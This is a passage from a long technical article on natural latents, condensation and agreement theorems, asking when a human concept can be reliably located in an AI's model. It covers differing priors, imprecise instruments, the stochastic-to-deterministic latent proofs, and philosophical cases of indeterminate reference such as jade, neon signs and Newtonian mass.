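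That is much less than a million bits, but the total variation distance between the agents' conclusions from Bob's typical latent value is almost 1, so they disagree almost completely. The construction helps when the latent takes a value that would be almost impossible by chance, such as a repeated million-bit string, because even a sceptic then has to accept the obvious explanation.

The post leaves open whether the improvement extends beyond this example. If it does, the definition of a natural latent could require robustness to updates. Resampling doesn't help agents with different data, because each needs probabilities for every part given the others.

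### One true distribution

A third proposal in the same post is to build the theory around a single true distribution that the environment follows. Each agent would look for latents that are natural under this distribution, as far as the agent can tell from limited data. The bound m + r1 + r2 then needs no correction for disagreement, because all three errors are calculated under the true distribution.

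This doesn't bring Alice's and Bob's concepts closer together. Whichever of them is wrong about the channel has a latent with a true error of about a million bits, so the theorem gives that agent no useful guarantee. The proposal guarantees translation only between agents who are both approximately right.

But it does give the agents something to test. Suppose Alice works out her concept from each of the two parts on 3,000 independent occasions and finds no mismatch. She can then be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below 0.1%. If it is, and the AI's latent mediates between the two parts, the argument in the last section implies that someone could use the latent to guess her concept correctly at least 99.9% of the time. Testing whether the latent mediates is harder, especially when the parts contain a lot of data. Neither test covers conditions unlike those on the 3,000 occasions.

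This proposal extends to different data more easily than the earlier ones, because a true distribution covers both the human's thermometers and the AI's pressure gauges, regardless of who reads them. The argument about the four instruments in the sealed vessel already relied on an assumption about that distribution. Someone still has to record both sets of readings together to check that assumption.

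### Shortest programs instead of probabilities

When a reader asked about agents with different prior beliefs, one of the theory's developers replied that their best current approach was to assume a universal prior. It gives every possible string of data a probability based on the computer programs that output it, with shorter programs counting for more. An ideal reasoner that makes predictions using this prior is called a Solomonoff inductor.

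*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops natural latents for these reasoners. The observables are now particular strings of bits, x1, x2 and so on, and the latent Λ is a string as well. Each xᵢ also has a string φᵢ (phi) for its remaining details. A Turing machine, which is an abstract general-purpose computer, has to output xᵢ when given Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the φ strings together are about as short as possible, given that they have to produce every one of the x strings.
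- Redundancy: for each i separately, Λ and φᵢ together are about as short as possible, given that they have to produce xᵢ alone.

For example, suppose two files start with the same 1,000 random bits, and each continues with 5,000 random bits of its own. The shortest description of either file is about 6,000 bits, and the shortest description of both is about 11,000. If Λ is the shared opening, it passes both tests. An empty Λ fails mediation because each φ must then include the opening, which brings the total to 12,000 bits instead of 11,000. If Λ is the whole first file, it passes mediation but fails redundancy, because describing the second file alone then takes 11,000 bits instead of 6,000.

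The main theorem still holds with program length in place of entropy. If one string passes mediation and another passes redundancy, a short program can compute the second from the first. Two strings that each pass both tests are therefore "isomorphic", meaning that a short program can translate in either direction. This improves on the original theorem by requiring the translation program to be short, though it may take a very long time to run. The original theorem allowed the earlier example of a scrambled temperature, which needed a table of about 3.1 million bits to decode.

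In the example that gives the post its title, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. They can't have learned each other's categories from a long list of labelled examples. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer could have pointed at a blue drink and been given a pink one.

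To explain why this doesn't happen, the post starts with a bar that serves only shots of vodka. The customer and the bartender each find a natural latent over the shots they have seen, and the two latents are isomorphic. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the latent with fresh random details, so the drink also fits the customer's latent. If the bar serves several types of drink, both look for a way to sort the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that share information must be in the same group.

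Program length also avoids the problem with the million-bit channel, because an inductor assesses particular messages rather than every possible message. If the output matches the input, describing both takes about a million bits, plus an instruction to copy. Bob's doubt about copying makes that instruction about 50 bits longer for him, but describing the two strings separately would take 2 million bits, so he finds the same latent as Alice. The author who recommended a universal prior claimed more generally that any difference between the agents' priors, measured in bits, is added to the error terms.

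Such an addition matters little for a concept of a million bits but could exceed the whole content of a small one. The post assumes that both inductors use the same Turing machine, and notes that with different machines, the error would also include the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the theorem guarantees nothing about a 3-bit temperature. Even with identical machines, the error bounds include terms that grow with the logarithm of the data's complexity, and log₂ of a million is about 20. The approach is therefore most useful for concepts with a lot of content, such as a detailed specification of a type of drink.

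The conditions are also uncomputable, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. Real agents would have to use practical compression methods, and the theorem doesn't establish whether two such methods would find the same latent.

A reviewer of the post liked the result but complained that it contained no rigorous examples or proofs that such latents exist. The reviewer guessed that one could construct examples by choosing a complex program as Λ, giving it long random strings as the φs, and using the outputs as data. This works only if the outputs reveal Λ, as the two files reveal their shared opening. If the program stores a random key and outputs the exclusive-or of the key and each φ, the outputs are just random strings that can be described without the key, so Λ fails the test. The reviewer also thought that categories partly depend on what an agent values, which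 the theory doesn't represent.

The post assumes that both inductors have already divided the world into the same drinks and observed all of them, which it calls the "most egregious simplification". The algorithmic approach therefore handles different priors but not, as it stands, different data. The requirement could be relaxed a little, because a string that is natural over many drinks is also natural over any two of them. The customer and the bartender could then each learn the category from different glasses, provided they assume, as with the four instruments, that one latent is natural over all the glasses. They would also need the same background knowledge, or at least to use only what they expect the other to know.

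### Evidence that both agents see

The inductors get past the counterexample because they have seen the message. As the last section showed, one message would also be enough for Alice and Bob. A channel that carried one bit at a time would take longer, because each match between input and output would only double Bob's odds in favour of copying. After 50 matches he would think copying and noise equally likely, and after 60 his odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of copying.

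Blackwell and Dubins's theorem from the last section gives general conditions for this convergence. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* separates the theorem into a one-way and a two-way version. If the AI gives no probability to anything the human rules out, then the AI is certain that their predictions for the entire future will eventually become close in total variation distance. For the human to be certain too, the human must also give no probability to anything the AI rules out.

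The one-way condition resembles the earlier condition for preserving certainties, which required Bob to rule out anything Alice ruled out. This one is stricter because it applies to the whole infinite stream of data, including long-run frequencies. The theorem also guarantees agreement only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes, so two agents could disagree for a long time about events that rarely leave evidence.

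Merging also requires both agents to observe the same stream, which rules out a human with thermometers and an AI with gauges.

### Agreement through conversation

Agents with different data could talk to each other instead. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, then the probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen completely different evidence.

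For example, suppose a gas is equally likely to be hot or cold. The human's thermometer is right 90% of the time, the AI's gauge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The thermometer shows hot, so the human announces a 90% probability that the gas is hot. The gauge shows cold, so the AI announces 20%. Each can work out the other's reading from the announcement. The thermometer reading gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of hot and the gauge reading gives 4 to 1 against, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour. Both agents therefore assign hot a probability of about 69%, although neither has seen the other's instrument.

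The result here depends mostly on the common prior. Both agents have to know how accurate the other's instrument is and how the errors are related, so they start with the same joint distribution over the two sets of data. The agents with the two fair bits had no such distribution, so they would have no basis for interpreting each other's announcements.

In the discussion of the two-spreadsheet model, one reader thought Aumann's theorem could be relaxed so that agents with different priors end up no further apart than they started. This is true of the ratio of their odds if they agree about how strong the evidence is, but their probabilities can move further apart. If one agent starts at 0.1% and the other at 0.001%, evidence with a strength of 10,000 to 1 takes them to about 91% and 9%. One of the theory's developers was doubtful because a difference in priors could still have a large effect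 on natural latents, as it does in the million-bit channel.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without assuming that agents have a common prior or that each agent's information divides the possible states of the world into separate cells. They replace the single prior with a family of probability measures, each conditional on some event, that must satisfy a chain rule.

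Agreement theorems like Aumann's, however general, concern the probability of an event, so both agents need to know which event they are discussing. The commenter who proposed the three spreadsheets raised this objection, noting that agents with different data may have different latents and "lack the language" to communicate the latents' values. This isn't a problem if the event is that a display both can see will light up, but if it is that the gas is hot, the AI first has to find the human's concept in its own model, which is the translation that natural latents were supposed to provide. Conversation can correct the agents' probabilities for the concept only after they have established that they share it.

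### What do two agents have to share in condensation?

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation has the same aim as natural latents but allows many latents at once. According to *Elementary Condensation*, an informal introduction, the theory claims roughly that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. That sounds as if it might cover agents who disagree about probabilities.

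The post *Condensation* explains the theory by comparing it to an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the equations are best put in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. The questions correspond to the variables the agent wants to explain, which Eisenstat calls "givens", and the notebooks correspond to latents.

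In the probabilistic version, there can be a latent for every group of givens. A group's *conditioned score* is the sum of the entropies of the latents that contribute to at least one of its members, counting for each latent only what broader latents don't already determine. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the givens in the group. If the two are equal for every group, the condensation is perfect.

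Suppose three sensors all detect a 3-bit temperature, and the first two also detect a 2-bit humidity. Each sensor also has 5 bits of noise, and all these quantities are independent. No natural latent exists over all three sensors, because temperature alone doesn't explain what the first two have in common, and the third can't detect humidity. But there is a perfect condensation, with a latent for temperature over all three sensors, one for humidity over the first two, and one for each sensor's noise. If we moved humidity into the broadest latent, the score for the third sensor alone would be 10 bits, though its entropy is 8. The theory could treat the earlier example of the doughnut boxes in the same way, with a latent for size over all three boxes and one for flavour over two.

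*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that when two agents have perfect condensations, each agent's bundle of latents for any group of givens determines the other's. The bundle contains the latent for that group and the latents for all larger groups that include it. In the sensor example, the agents' temperature latents must match, and so must their temperature and humidity latents taken together. Their humidity latents alone need not match, because one agent could store humidity in a code that depends on the temperature. Agreement about natural latents is the special case with a single shared latent.

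The agents need the same givens with the same joint distribution, but not the same latents or the same expectations about which questions visitors will ask. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, describes the theorem as a comparison of two latent variable models of one underlying set of random variables. *Condensation* suggests thinking of the givens as questions of interest or as variables that an agent already believes in, so they don't have to be raw sensor readings. A human and an AI with different sensors could try to start from questions they both understand. They would still have to identify those questions in both models and agree on the probability of every combination of answers.

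The million-bit channel is as much of a problem for condensation as for natural latents, though this is from an elementary check and not a published result. Alice can use the million-bit message as the shared latent for both ends of the channel, plus a correction for the rare occasions when the output differs from it. Bob can use a separate latent for each end and leave the shared latent empty. Each condensation is perfect to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's probabilities, even though the two shared latents are so different.

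Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even when the agents agree. *Condensation* attributes this to the fact that three variables can share information that no two of them share. A simple example is a staircase lamp that either of two switches can toggle. If the givens are the two switches and the lamp, any two are independent, so there is no information to put in a latent shared by a pair. Encoding each given separately takes 3 bits in total, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third.

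Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect condensations, in which information may leak between neighbouring latents. *Research directions in condensation* looks for conditions under which that theorem gives useful bounds, and says that less artificial examples than sums of dice rolls would help. For instance, two agents can summarise a random walk by each recording its position at a different set of times. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few of one agent's latents nearly determine each of the other's. Two questions in the survey are whether that is the best possible result and whether it extends to more complicated systems, such as a magnet near its critical temperature.

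An algorithmic version of condensation might avoid the problem of different probabilities, as the algorithmic version of natural latents does. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches one but calls it somewhat flawed, mainly because it stores small pieces of information inefficiently. If 70% of the bits in a random string are 1s, each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, but a separate latent string for it has to be at least one bit long. Storing a thousand such bits separately would therefore take at least 1,000 bits, compared with about 881 if they were compressed together. The post also describes a better approach, which it attributes to Eisenstat. In that approach the broadest latent assigns probabilities to the others, but the post says this version may be unfinished and unpublished.

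## What if the human's observations only loosely fix the concept?

Even when a human and an AI agree on every probability, the guarantee requires each part of the data to determine the human's concept almost exactly. Readings from ordinary instruments often don't. A household thermometer might be accurate to within one degree, and an AI's sensor to within a thousandth of a degree. The same concept can then satisfy the redundancy condition over the AI's data but fail it over the human's.

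### A thermometer accurate to one degree

Suppose the temperature of a gas is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 °C. The human has a thermometer in each of two chunks, and the AI has a sensor in each. The errors are independent of each other, and are spread evenly over ±1 degree for the human and ±0.001 degrees for the AI. The table shows how much uncertainty a single reading leaves about three versions of the concept. (These calculations are elementary and not from the published work.)

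| Concept | Total content | Left after one human reading | Left after one AI reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in whole degrees | 6.6 bits | 1.35 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| Ten-degree band | 3.3 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.00013 bits |
| Above or below 50 °C | 1 bit | 0.014 bits | 0.000014 bits |

The temperature in whole degrees is a nearly perfect redund for the AI but a poor one for the human. The bound for finer data still applies in the AI's model, because it requires only that each of the AI's own parts fix the concept. If the AI's latent mediates between its two sensors with error m, someone who knows the latent has at most m + 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the temperature in whole degrees.

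But the human can't get this assurance from the thermometers alone and has to know something about the AI's sensors. Another AI might model only the human's readings and use the first one as its latent. That latent mediates perfectly between the readings but leaves 1.35 bits of uncertainty about the concept. Replacing one thermometer with a precise sensor wouldn't help, because the AI could use the other thermometer's reading as its latent.

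Translation in the other direction is worse. The temperature in hundredths of a degree has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, and one human reading leaves about 7.6 of those bits unknown.

These figures measure uncertainty, not how often someone would guess wrong. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as having low conditional entropy, and leaves open whether some function of the data then gives the right value with high probability. For a single variable, such a function exists, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Someone who guesses the temperature in whole degrees from one AI reading will therefore be wrong at most 0.07% of the time.

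### Why rounding helps only away from the boundaries

Wider bands lower the average error because fewer temperatures are close to a boundary. But if the human's thermometer reads exactly 50, which is a boundary, the temperature is equally likely to be on either side. The reading then leaves a full bit of uncertainty about which, however wide the bands are.

The averages in the table therefore depend on how often the temperature is near a boundary. Suppose a thermostat keeps the gas between 49 and 51 °C, with every temperature in that range equally likely. One human reading leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty about whether the gas is above or below 50, up from 0.014, and the best guess is wrong a quarter of the time. One AI reading leaves only 0.0007 bits. Moving the human's boundary to 45 would remove the error, but the gas would then always be above the boundary, so the concept would carry no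 information about it.

Rounding also makes the concept a worse mediator. In the original example, the human's two readings share about 4.9 bits of information. They still share about 1.8 bits once the ten-degree band is known, because if one reading is near the top of the band, the other probably is too. This doesn't matter for finding the band in the AI's model, since the human's concept only has to be a redund for that. But it means the band is not a natural latent over the human's readings and would not determine another agent's redunds.

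This trade-off remains even with better instruments. The errors depend on how wide the bands are relative to the instrument's precision, so the AI's errors with hundredth-degree bands are almost the same as the human's with ten-degree bands. But 1.8 bits is a much smaller share of the AI's 13.3-bit concept than of the human's 3.3-bit concept.

The human could also take more readings. The average of a million has the same standard deviation as one AI reading if the temperature stays the same and the errors are independent.

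More readings aren't always available, and some concepts have no good instrument. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, the reader who suggested that people could estimate their concepts from an AI's latents added that people often care about things that typical sensors don't approximately determine. Suppose a nurse wants to know whether a patient is in pain, and yes and no are equally likely. The nurse has two signs, the patient's expression and heart rate. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Either sign alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so even with a perfect mediator, the bound is 1.44 bits. The concept contains only 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing about whether an AI that models these two signs has a concept of pain.

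### A looser definition of redundancy

Stochastic natural latents relax the redundancy condition. Each part of the data no longer has to fix the latent's value, but it must give all the information about the latent that the two parts give together. The three conditions are:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

I(Λ; X2 | X1) = 0

I(Λ; X1 | X2) = 0

The first condition is mediation, as before. The others mean that once someone has seen one part, the other gives no further information about the latent. For approximate latents, each quantity has to be small instead of zero. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because once X1 is known, X2 can't give more information about Λ than the remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X1).

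A reader of the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples depending on the temperature. To add numbers, suppose a bathroom has eight equally likely temperatures, and the mirror fogs up and skin gets goose pimples at the four lowest. The temperature is then an exact stochastic natural latent. Once someone has seen the mirror, they learn nothing more about the temperature by looking at their skin, but they still have 2 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty.

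The example works only if the mirror and the skin respond to the same temperatures, as a reply in the discussion pointed out. If goose pimples also appeared at the fifth-lowest temperature, the skin would give about 0.41 bits of information that the mirror doesn't, and the mirror would give about 0.45 bits that the skin doesn't. For a similar reason, the human's two thermometers don't meet even the looser definition. The exact temperature mediates perfectly between their readings, but a second reading lowers the uncertainty about the temperature by 0.72 bits on average.

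The guarantee is also weaker. In a version of their paper dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic definition and asked when Alice's latent can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of Bob's. If her latent is a stochastic natural latent, then it gives no information about the data beyond what Bob's latent gives. Let m be Bob's mediation error, and let ρ1 and ρ2 be Alice's two new redundancy errors. The earlier derivation then gives, with only small changes:

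I(ΛA; X1, X2 | ΛB) ≤ m + ρ1 + ρ2

This requires the two latents to be related only through the data. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates both versions of the theorem in this language.

Someone who knows Bob's latent can then randomly choose a value for Alice's with the right probabilities, but can't necessarily work out its actual value. In the bathroom, suppose Bob's latent is whether the mirror is foggy. If it is, Alice can pick one of the four lowest temperatures at random. Her choice will match everything the mirror and skin reveal, but it will be the wrong temperature three times out of four. This is fine if she only wants to predict mirrors.

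### The 2025 proof and its withdrawal

In the bathroom, whether the temperature is in the lower half can be translated exactly. The mirror and the skin each fix it, so it is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured more generally that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by only a constant factor.

This would help people with imprecise instruments. If their data had a good stochastic natural latent, they would know that it also had a concept they could fix almost exactly from either part, and that concept would have the stronger guarantee. This would also help with searching for concepts, because it is relatively easy to test data for a stochastic natural latent. One looks for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

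In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for settling the question. On 22 August 2025, they claimed a proof with a factor of 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first resampled the latent, which means drawing a new value for it based on only one part of the data, so that one redundancy condition held exactly. They then chose a latent whose three errors couldn't all be improved together, and merged any of its values that implied the same probabilities for one part of the data. The merged latent was a function of that part.

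The first step relied on an earlier post by the same authors, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which argued that resampling increases the redundancy error by a factor of at most 9. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it. The argument shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with a constant most of the time, then used an approximation to KL divergence that works only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1. Shrinking doesn't change that ratio. For example, multiplying probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 by a thousandth makes their difference tiny, but one is still twice the other.

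Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. Both pairs of researchers had seen such cases in numerical searches and at first attributed them to rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed the problem and found cases in which the factor grows without limit, so the claim about redundancy fails even with a larger constant. A reader later suggested that this happens because the original errors are averages under the original distribution, which gives little weight to rare combinations of data and latent values. Resampling can make those combinations more common, so their errors count for more.

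At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They added notices to their posts saying that the proof had failed and the problem was open again. The uniqueness theorem in their September 2025 paper was unaffected, because it covers deterministic latents directly. But they had relied on the withdrawn proof to justify leaving stochastic latents out of the paper.

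### Measuring error with a metric

On 31 October 2025, Lorell (2025) proved a version of the resampling claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions, U and V, with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U ‖ V) = ½ D(U ‖ M) + ½ D(V ‖ M)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, U and V, then draws a sample from the chosen one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between U and V is the average information the sample gives about how the coin landed. It ranges from 0 bits if U and V are the same to 1 bit if they have no outcomes in common.

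The square root of this divergence is a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between two distributions is at most the total length of any route between them through other distributions. Resampling changes a distribution in steps, so the proof can add up the lengths of the steps. KL divergence doesn't allow this, as the million-bit channel showed.

Let ε1, ε2 and εmed be the original latent's errors for the two redundancy conditions and mediation, now measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. If someone resamples the latent from X1, the first redundancy error becomes zero. The other two become at most:

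new ε2 ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²

new εmed ≤ (2√ε1 + √εmed)²

For example, if all three errors start at 0.001 bits, none can exceed 0.009 bits afterwards. This result also covers mediation, while the withdrawn claim covered only redundancy.

It still didn't restore the proof that a deterministic latent exists, because the later steps relied on KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon error can also be small when a lot of information is lost. In the million-bit channel with a 0.001 chance of noise, the output leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the message on average, but the corresponding Jensen-Shannon error is at most about 0.002 bits.

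Lorell wasn't sure whether the theory should switch to the new measure and wanted a stronger reason for choosing one. A reader argued that KL divergence is asymmetric for a good reason, since it measures how much is lost by using a false distribution when another is true, and that anyone who wants it to be symmetric probably needs a different tool. Another reader thought KL divergence suited the theory because minds should prefer models that make prediction and compression efficient.

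### Copy one part or use a constant

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture with KL divergence. They started with two latents that exist for any data. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) also uses these latents to derive a general bound.

One is a copy of X2. Like any copy of one part, it mediates perfectly, and X2 fixes it exactly, so the only error is the uncertainty that X1 leaves about it, H(X2 | X1). Copying X1 instead gives an error of H(X1 | X2). The other latent is a constant, which has no redundancy error but leaves everything the two parts share unexplained, so its mediation error is I(X1; X2). Choosing the best of these gives a deterministic latent whose largest error is

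min[ I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2), H(X2 | X1) ]

Copying therefore works well when the parts are closely related, and a constant when they are nearly independent. The two hot-or-cold thermometers from an earlier example, each wrong 1% of the time, disagree about 2% of the time. Copying one of them gives an error of 0.14 bits, and a constant gives 0.86 bits. For any two fair binary readings, the bound is at most half a bit, which it reaches when they disagree 11% of the time.

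Gillen searched numerically for the best latents in a family of distributions with a parameter α, from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for none. He scored each latent by the sum of its errors. The best deterministic score stayed close to the copy-or-constant bound, and the optimiser switched from copying to a constant at an α of about 0.1. The best stochastic latents had lower scores for α between 0 and one third, but the deterministic score never seemed to be more than twice the stochastic one. From one third upwards, the best scores were the same. Other families that he and Harwood tried gave similar results.

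This was evidence for the conjecture but not a proof, and the bound is much looser for data with more structure. Two files that share 1,000 random bits and each have 5,000 more of their own have an exact natural latent, the shared part, but the copy-or-constant bound is 1,000 bits. Harwood and Gillen had hoped to show that no stochastic latent could have a total error much smaller than the bound. This example shows that the claim is false for some distributions, though it might be true for simple ones.

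*Preserving mutual information terms ⟹ (Stochastic ⟹ Deterministic Natural latent)* takes another approach, based on the fact that a stochastic latent's errors depend only on how much information it has about X1, about X2 and about both together. For example, I(Λ; X2 | X1) equals I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(Λ; X1). A function of the data with the same three amounts of information would therefore have the same errors, even under the deterministic definition. The difficulty is proving that such a function always exists, at least approximately.

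### The 2026 proof

In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture. He had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values. If some latent has stochastic errors that add up to ε, then some function of the data has deterministic errors that add up to at most Cε, where C is the same for all distributions. Another researcher, who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, linked the proof to that version and checked it with a stricter tool.

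Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Contributors to the discussion lowered this to 698 and then to 96, and one reported a lower limit of 1.948, so the best possible value may be close to the factor of 2 seen in the numerical searches. The constant matters in practice because guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits requires a stochastic latent with a total error of at most about 0.001 bits if C is 96, but at most 0.05 bits if C is 2. The contributor who reported the lower limit also extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

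A stronger version, which requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits that sometimes differ, and a latent equals X1 on a random 1% of occasions and is blank otherwise. It mediates slightly better than a constant and has a very small redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so to mediate better than a constant it has to vary with the data on every occasion. Its total redundancy error is then at least 100 times as large.

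The theorem doesn't guarantee that the deterministic latent carries any information about the human's concept. The nurse's two signs agree only 68% of the time and share 0.096 bits of information, so a constant has a total error of 0.096 bits. Pain has a total stochastic error of about 0.36 bits, because each sign adds information about pain that the other doesn't give. Any function of the two signs that isn't constant has a total error of at least 0.90 bits. The best deterministic latent is therefore the constant, which carries no information about whether the patient is in pain.

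## When the AI sees cases the human never has, what does the human's concept pick out?

A concept can work in every case a person has met and still be unclear when applied to a new one. People carved jade for thousands of years before mineralogists found that the word covers two minerals. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, but they look and feel much the same. An AI with chemical data would have a category for each. The carver's concept still works, because anyone who knows which of the two minerals a stone is also knows that it is jade. The human's category is a function of the AI's, as in the earlier result for finer data.

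A neon sign is a harder case. Suppose a potter has two rules for telling whether something is as hot as a working kiln: a probe touching it reads over 1,000 °C, f1(X1), and it glows orange, f2(X2). The rules have agreed about everything the potter has handled, but they disagree about a neon sign, which glows orange and is barely warm. The current gives the sign's electrons the energies of a gas at tens of thousands of degrees, while its atoms stay close to room temperature. The probe responds to the atoms, and the glow comes from atoms that fast electrons have struck.

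Most people would accept the probe's reading, but physicists who study such gases assign them two temperatures, one for the atoms and one for the electrons. An AI could know all of this and still not know whether the potter's concept of "hot" covers the sign. This differs from the jade case, where the AI's categories divide the human's category, because the cues that made up the potter's concept don't all occur together in the sign, and the concept could be extended to it in two ways.

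### Two rules for the same latent

In the potter's experience, f1(X1) = f2(X2) without exception, so both rules define the same natural latent. Suppose an AI gives neon signs a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally between hot kilns and cold ones. Under its probabilities, the glow leaves about 0.010 bits of uncertainty about the probe's answer, and the probe leaves about 0.010 bits about the glow's answer. The theorem's bound is therefore the same for both rules. If the AI's latent mediates exactly, someone who knows it has at most 0.010 bits of uncertainty about either answer, out of 1 bit. (This calculation is elementary and not from the published work.)

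The uniqueness of natural latents doesn't help here. In the approximate case it holds only up to errors of this size, so two latents that differ only for neon signs count as practically the same. A small average error also doesn't guarantee a small error on the signs alone, just as it didn't after very surprising news. An AI that tracks atoms and electrons separately might determine both answers exactly, and the potter would then have two perfect translations of what had seemed to be one concept.

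The exact guarantee doesn't apply either, because it holds only if the AI rules out whatever the human rules out, and the AI knows that the cues can disagree. Each kind of object on which they disagree doubles the number of rules that fit everything the potter has seen, since a rule could follow the probe for neon signs and the glow for something else. With ten such kinds, 1,024 rules fit.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents can carry an old scientific theory's terms into a new one. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts, then someone using the old theory can guarantee that their terms are compatible with the new one by choosing natural latents over those parts. The potter's concept of a hot kiln carries over because the potter's theory was right about kilns, but the guarantee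 doesn't cover neon signs, which the theory got wrong.

### Does the underlying nature decide?

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what a word picks out depends partly on the nature of the things people apply it to, even if nobody yet knows that nature. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes and oceans hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he called XYZ. In 1750 a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam held that the first person's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and the second person's to XYZ. When people point at a glass and call its contents water, they mean whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and scientists may take a long time to find out what that liquid is.

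If this is right, a latent computed from the human's observations isn't yet the human's concept. The two people in 1750 have the same latent over look, taste and behaviour, so the theorem would find the same category in an AI's model for both of them, one that includes both H₂O and XYZ. To find what the person on Earth meant, someone would have to check which of the AI's finer categories that person's samples of water belong to, and use that category for new cases.

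To support his view, Putnam imagined that Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test for gold available to him but that modern chemists could distinguish from gold. Putnam thought that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, and that he would have agreed if someone had shown him that it melted or conducted differently from gold. People also rely on experts. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but by "elm" he still meant elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. An AI might one day be the expert for many human words, and the extension of a person's word would then depend on more than that person's data.

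But the samples have to share one relevant nature. Putnam used jade as an example of a word whose samples have two natures, and said that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. He also accepted that the relevant properties depend on people's interests, since "water" can mean the pure chemical or the contents of Lake Michigan. His criterion doesn't settle the potter's case, because the atoms and the electrons were both hot in every working kiln, and a neon sign shares only part of that nature.

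Putnam's treatment of Twin Earth is also disputed. *Externalism without Essentialism* notes that he later distanced himself from Saul Kripke's claim that natural kinds have essences, and argues that without that claim, Putnam's view can't support his intuition about Twin Earth. The paper also considers Kripke's claim untenable, given how scientists classify things.

### "Mass" after relativity

Mass in physics is a well-known case in which two cues for one concept turned out to identify different quantities. Before relativity, physicists could take an object's mass to be both its momentum divided by its velocity and a property on which all observers agree. In relativity, momentum divided by velocity is relativistic mass, which grows with speed, and the property on which all observers agree is proper mass. The two differ by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner in flight, but for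 a particle at 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% larger.

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact settles whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or proper mass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as saying that "mass" partially referred to both. A Newtonian's sentence is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "Momentum is mass times velocity" holds only for relativistic mass, and "mass is the same for all observers" holds only for proper mass, so neither is simply true or false. Someone who asserts both together says something false on either reading.

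An AI could use the same method to translate a human concept. It would call an object hot if the object is hot under both of the potter's rules, call it not hot if it is hot under neither, and otherwise report that the concept has no settled answer. This would preserve everything the potter knew about kilns, and the AI would flag the neon sign instead of silently choosing an answer. The method would not help a potter who needed a decision about the sign.

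Some philosophers think this kind of indeterminacy is rarer or less harmful than Field's example suggests. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging a physical term by whether one can specify its referent within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. A human who trusted a translation only within familiar conditions would be following similar advice, but it wouldn't help them with neon signs.

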